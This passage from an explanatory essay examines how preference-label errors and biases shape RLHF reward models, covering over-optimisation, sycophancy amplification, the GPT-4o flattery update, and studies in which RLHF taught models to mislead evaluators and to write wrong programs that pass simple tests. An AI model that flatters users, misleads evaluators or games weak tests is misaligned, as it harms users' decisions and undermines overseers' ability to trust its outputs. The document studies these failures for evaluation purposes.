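of the comparisons. The fitted reward gap falls from 0.85 to 0.32, but A keeps the higher score, and accuracy depends only on which score is higher. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern, with predicted probabilities moving towards 50% as they swapped more labels.

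A reward model's accuracy is a poor indicator of bad labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses halved in a small reward model when about 16% of labels were wrong, and in a larger one when about 33% were. Wu also used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and judged their picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, because such labels contain no information. The corrupted model's own scores still rose as it chose from more answers, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the picks were improving.

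The effect of label errors also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu swapped the 30% of labels on pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the signal nearly disappeared, but swapping the same number of clear-cut pairs left it largely intact. Annotators are also most likely to disagree on close pairs, so an inspector should ask for the error rate on those pairs separately.

Removing close pairs is one remedy. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made the reward model worse. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained better reward models after filtering out pairs with small gaps. They calculate that measuring a close preference properly would take 28 to 97 annotations per pair, depending on how close it is and the confidence required.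 But filtering can go too far, as in *Secrets of RLHF Part II*, where a reward model trained on only the strongest preferences learned surface patterns.

Annotators may not notice a wrong label even when they see it again. Wu asked 50 people to choose between responses and then explain their choices, but sometimes presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some wrote reasons that fitted the rejected response. A written justification is therefore weak evidence that the recorded choice is the one the annotator made.

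### How a small bias in the labels can grow

Unlike random errors, a bias that annotators share can grow during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that training makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs when responses that agree tend to earn higher rewards than responses that correct the user.

Suppose annotators prefer an agreeing response to a correction 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln 1.5. If all agreeing responses earn the same reward, and so do all corrections, then ideal training gives

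odds of agreeing after training = odds before × 1.5^β

where β measures how strongly training pursues reward over staying close to the starting model. A model that agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time starts with odds of 0.25. With β = 5 it would agree about 65% of the time, and with β = 10 about 94%.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models. For each question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses received a higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set increased agreement with the user on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

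The experiment starts from finished reward models, so it doesn't show how much of the bias came from annotators. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when people judge answers to their own prompts, because they may share the misconception in the prompt.

### Correct labels do not prevent over-optimisation

Even a dataset with no wrong labels can produce a reward model that a language model learns to exploit during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed this by using a large reward model in place of human annotators. In each of 100,000 comparisons, the large model labelled the response it scored higher as better, so every label was correct by definition. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised language models against them. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but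 the large model's scores rose and then fell.

When the researchers picked the best of n responses, the true score followed

R = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's responses have moved from those of the starting model. The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. The true score peaks at d = a/(2b), and by d = a/b the model is no better than at the start. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. More comparisons raised the true score and reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

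Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much extra data helps. In their model, the achievable improvement grows roughly in line with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fitted the predicted dependence on M well. That is a 500-fold increase in data, but it raises √log M by only about 40%. The trend persisted when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels.

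The formula also implies that the safe amount of optimisation depends on the size of the dataset, so an inspector would need the training run's KL divergence as well as the label records. Both studies used a reward model in place of human judges, so the exact curves may differ for human preferences.

One difficulty is that training changes the model's responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the trained model may write answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. Tests on held-back comparisons can then mislead. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compared rewards learned with and without labelling errors in an experiment that did not involve language. The reward learned with errors appeared closer to the true reward on behaviour like that in the training data, but further from it on the behaviour that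 arose during optimisation.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that a perfectly accurate reward model that gives the starting model's responses nearly equal scores can produce a worse language model than less accurate reward models do.

### When people approve more wrong answers

If training makes mistakes harder to spot, human evaluators may miss them too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems, where correctness could be checked independently. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten minutes to judge each program.

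| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model for general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. After RLHF, the models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read.

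In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much the experiment shows about ordinary RLHF. They report that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models never received the stories. Both the language model and the reward model had little information to use except how persuasive an answer sounded.

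The critics reran the story task with the general reward model, using full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. When they went back to the shortened stories with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the model still did not exploit the reward. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it may not fully explain why the original model became misleading. The critics repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

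So the original percentages are a poor guide to what RLHF usually does, but they still show that people can approve more answers without the answers getting better. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence from a study of people making choices with an AI assistant's help. Paltering (misleading someone with selective truths) harmed their decisions more after RLHF, although vague wording harmed them less.

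The dispute also suggests that an inspector should compare what the annotators saw with what the reward model receives, since label statistics don't cover this. If annotators read the whole story and the reward model gets only the answer, the model can't learn what made their labels right.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably amplified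 the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Better annotation of the existing data would not necessarily have prevented this. Suppose the primary signal, with a weight of 1, scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If feedback has a weight of 0.4, the honest answer's total is 0.2 higher. At a weight of 0.6, it is 0.2 lower, although no label has changed. An inspector would therefore need to know every reward signal and its weight.

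OpenAI says its standard evaluations generally looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. Although OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, the company had no release test for it.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't give the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from user feedback.

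### Does testing the finished model make label evidence secondary?

There is a good case for relying mainly on tests. A test of the finished model covers the labels, the reward model, the weights and the training run together. A chatbot can recommend a fatal dose even if 99.9% of the labels were correct. The connection between labels and behaviour is also poorly understood. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) calls the link between annotation quality and model performance unclear, even though it is about getting better annotations.

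Tests also have limits. A developer would need to check about 30,000 random conversations and find no dangerous advice to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 contains it. Those conversations would also have to resemble real use, and someone would have to recognise every failure. Burton warns that failures are not spread evenly over possible inputs and that nobody can fully describe the inputs a complex system will receive.

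Label evidence can point to failures that random tests would probably miss. For example, if the records contain no comparisons about children's doses, a tester can check how the model handles them. Label evidence can also help explain a failure after a test finds one, by showing whether the guideline was wrong, annotators ignored it, or training went wrong despite correct labels. When a developer changes a rule or adds a reward signal, traceable records show which labels and tests to recheck.

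Some faults are easier to find in the data than in a model's scores. Wu describes a bug in the ratings of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People discovered the bug only by inspecting the data, months after the dataset's release.

A failed test should outweigh any amount of good label evidence, because it shows that the model can do harm. A known fault in the labels remains a concern even after the model passes a test, if the test contained few cases that the fault would affect. Testing therefore has to support the main claim that the model is safe enough. Label evidence helps to decide which tests are needed and what to fix when one fails.

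### When a program gives the reward

Developers also train models with automatic rewards, where a program checks, for example, whether code passes its tests or a proof is valid. OpenAI says it considers correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like an answer, among other things, when choosing reward signals. As more of the training depends on automatic checks, human labels can explain less of the model's behaviour. For example, even a perfect audit of the preference data might reveal little about why a model writes code the way it does.

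Automatic rewards avoid annotators' biases, but they need evidence too. Shapira and colleagues argue that if such a reward favours a bad outcome, the check was badly specified. In their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model when its program passed two simple tests, and the model learned to write wrong programs that also passed people's own tests. When they rewarded full correctness instead, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often.

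For code, an inspector would learn more from the test suite than from statistics on annotator agreement. No program can yet check whether an answer to a frightened patient is kind or suitably cautious, so training for those qualities still depends on people's judgements, or on models that imitate them.
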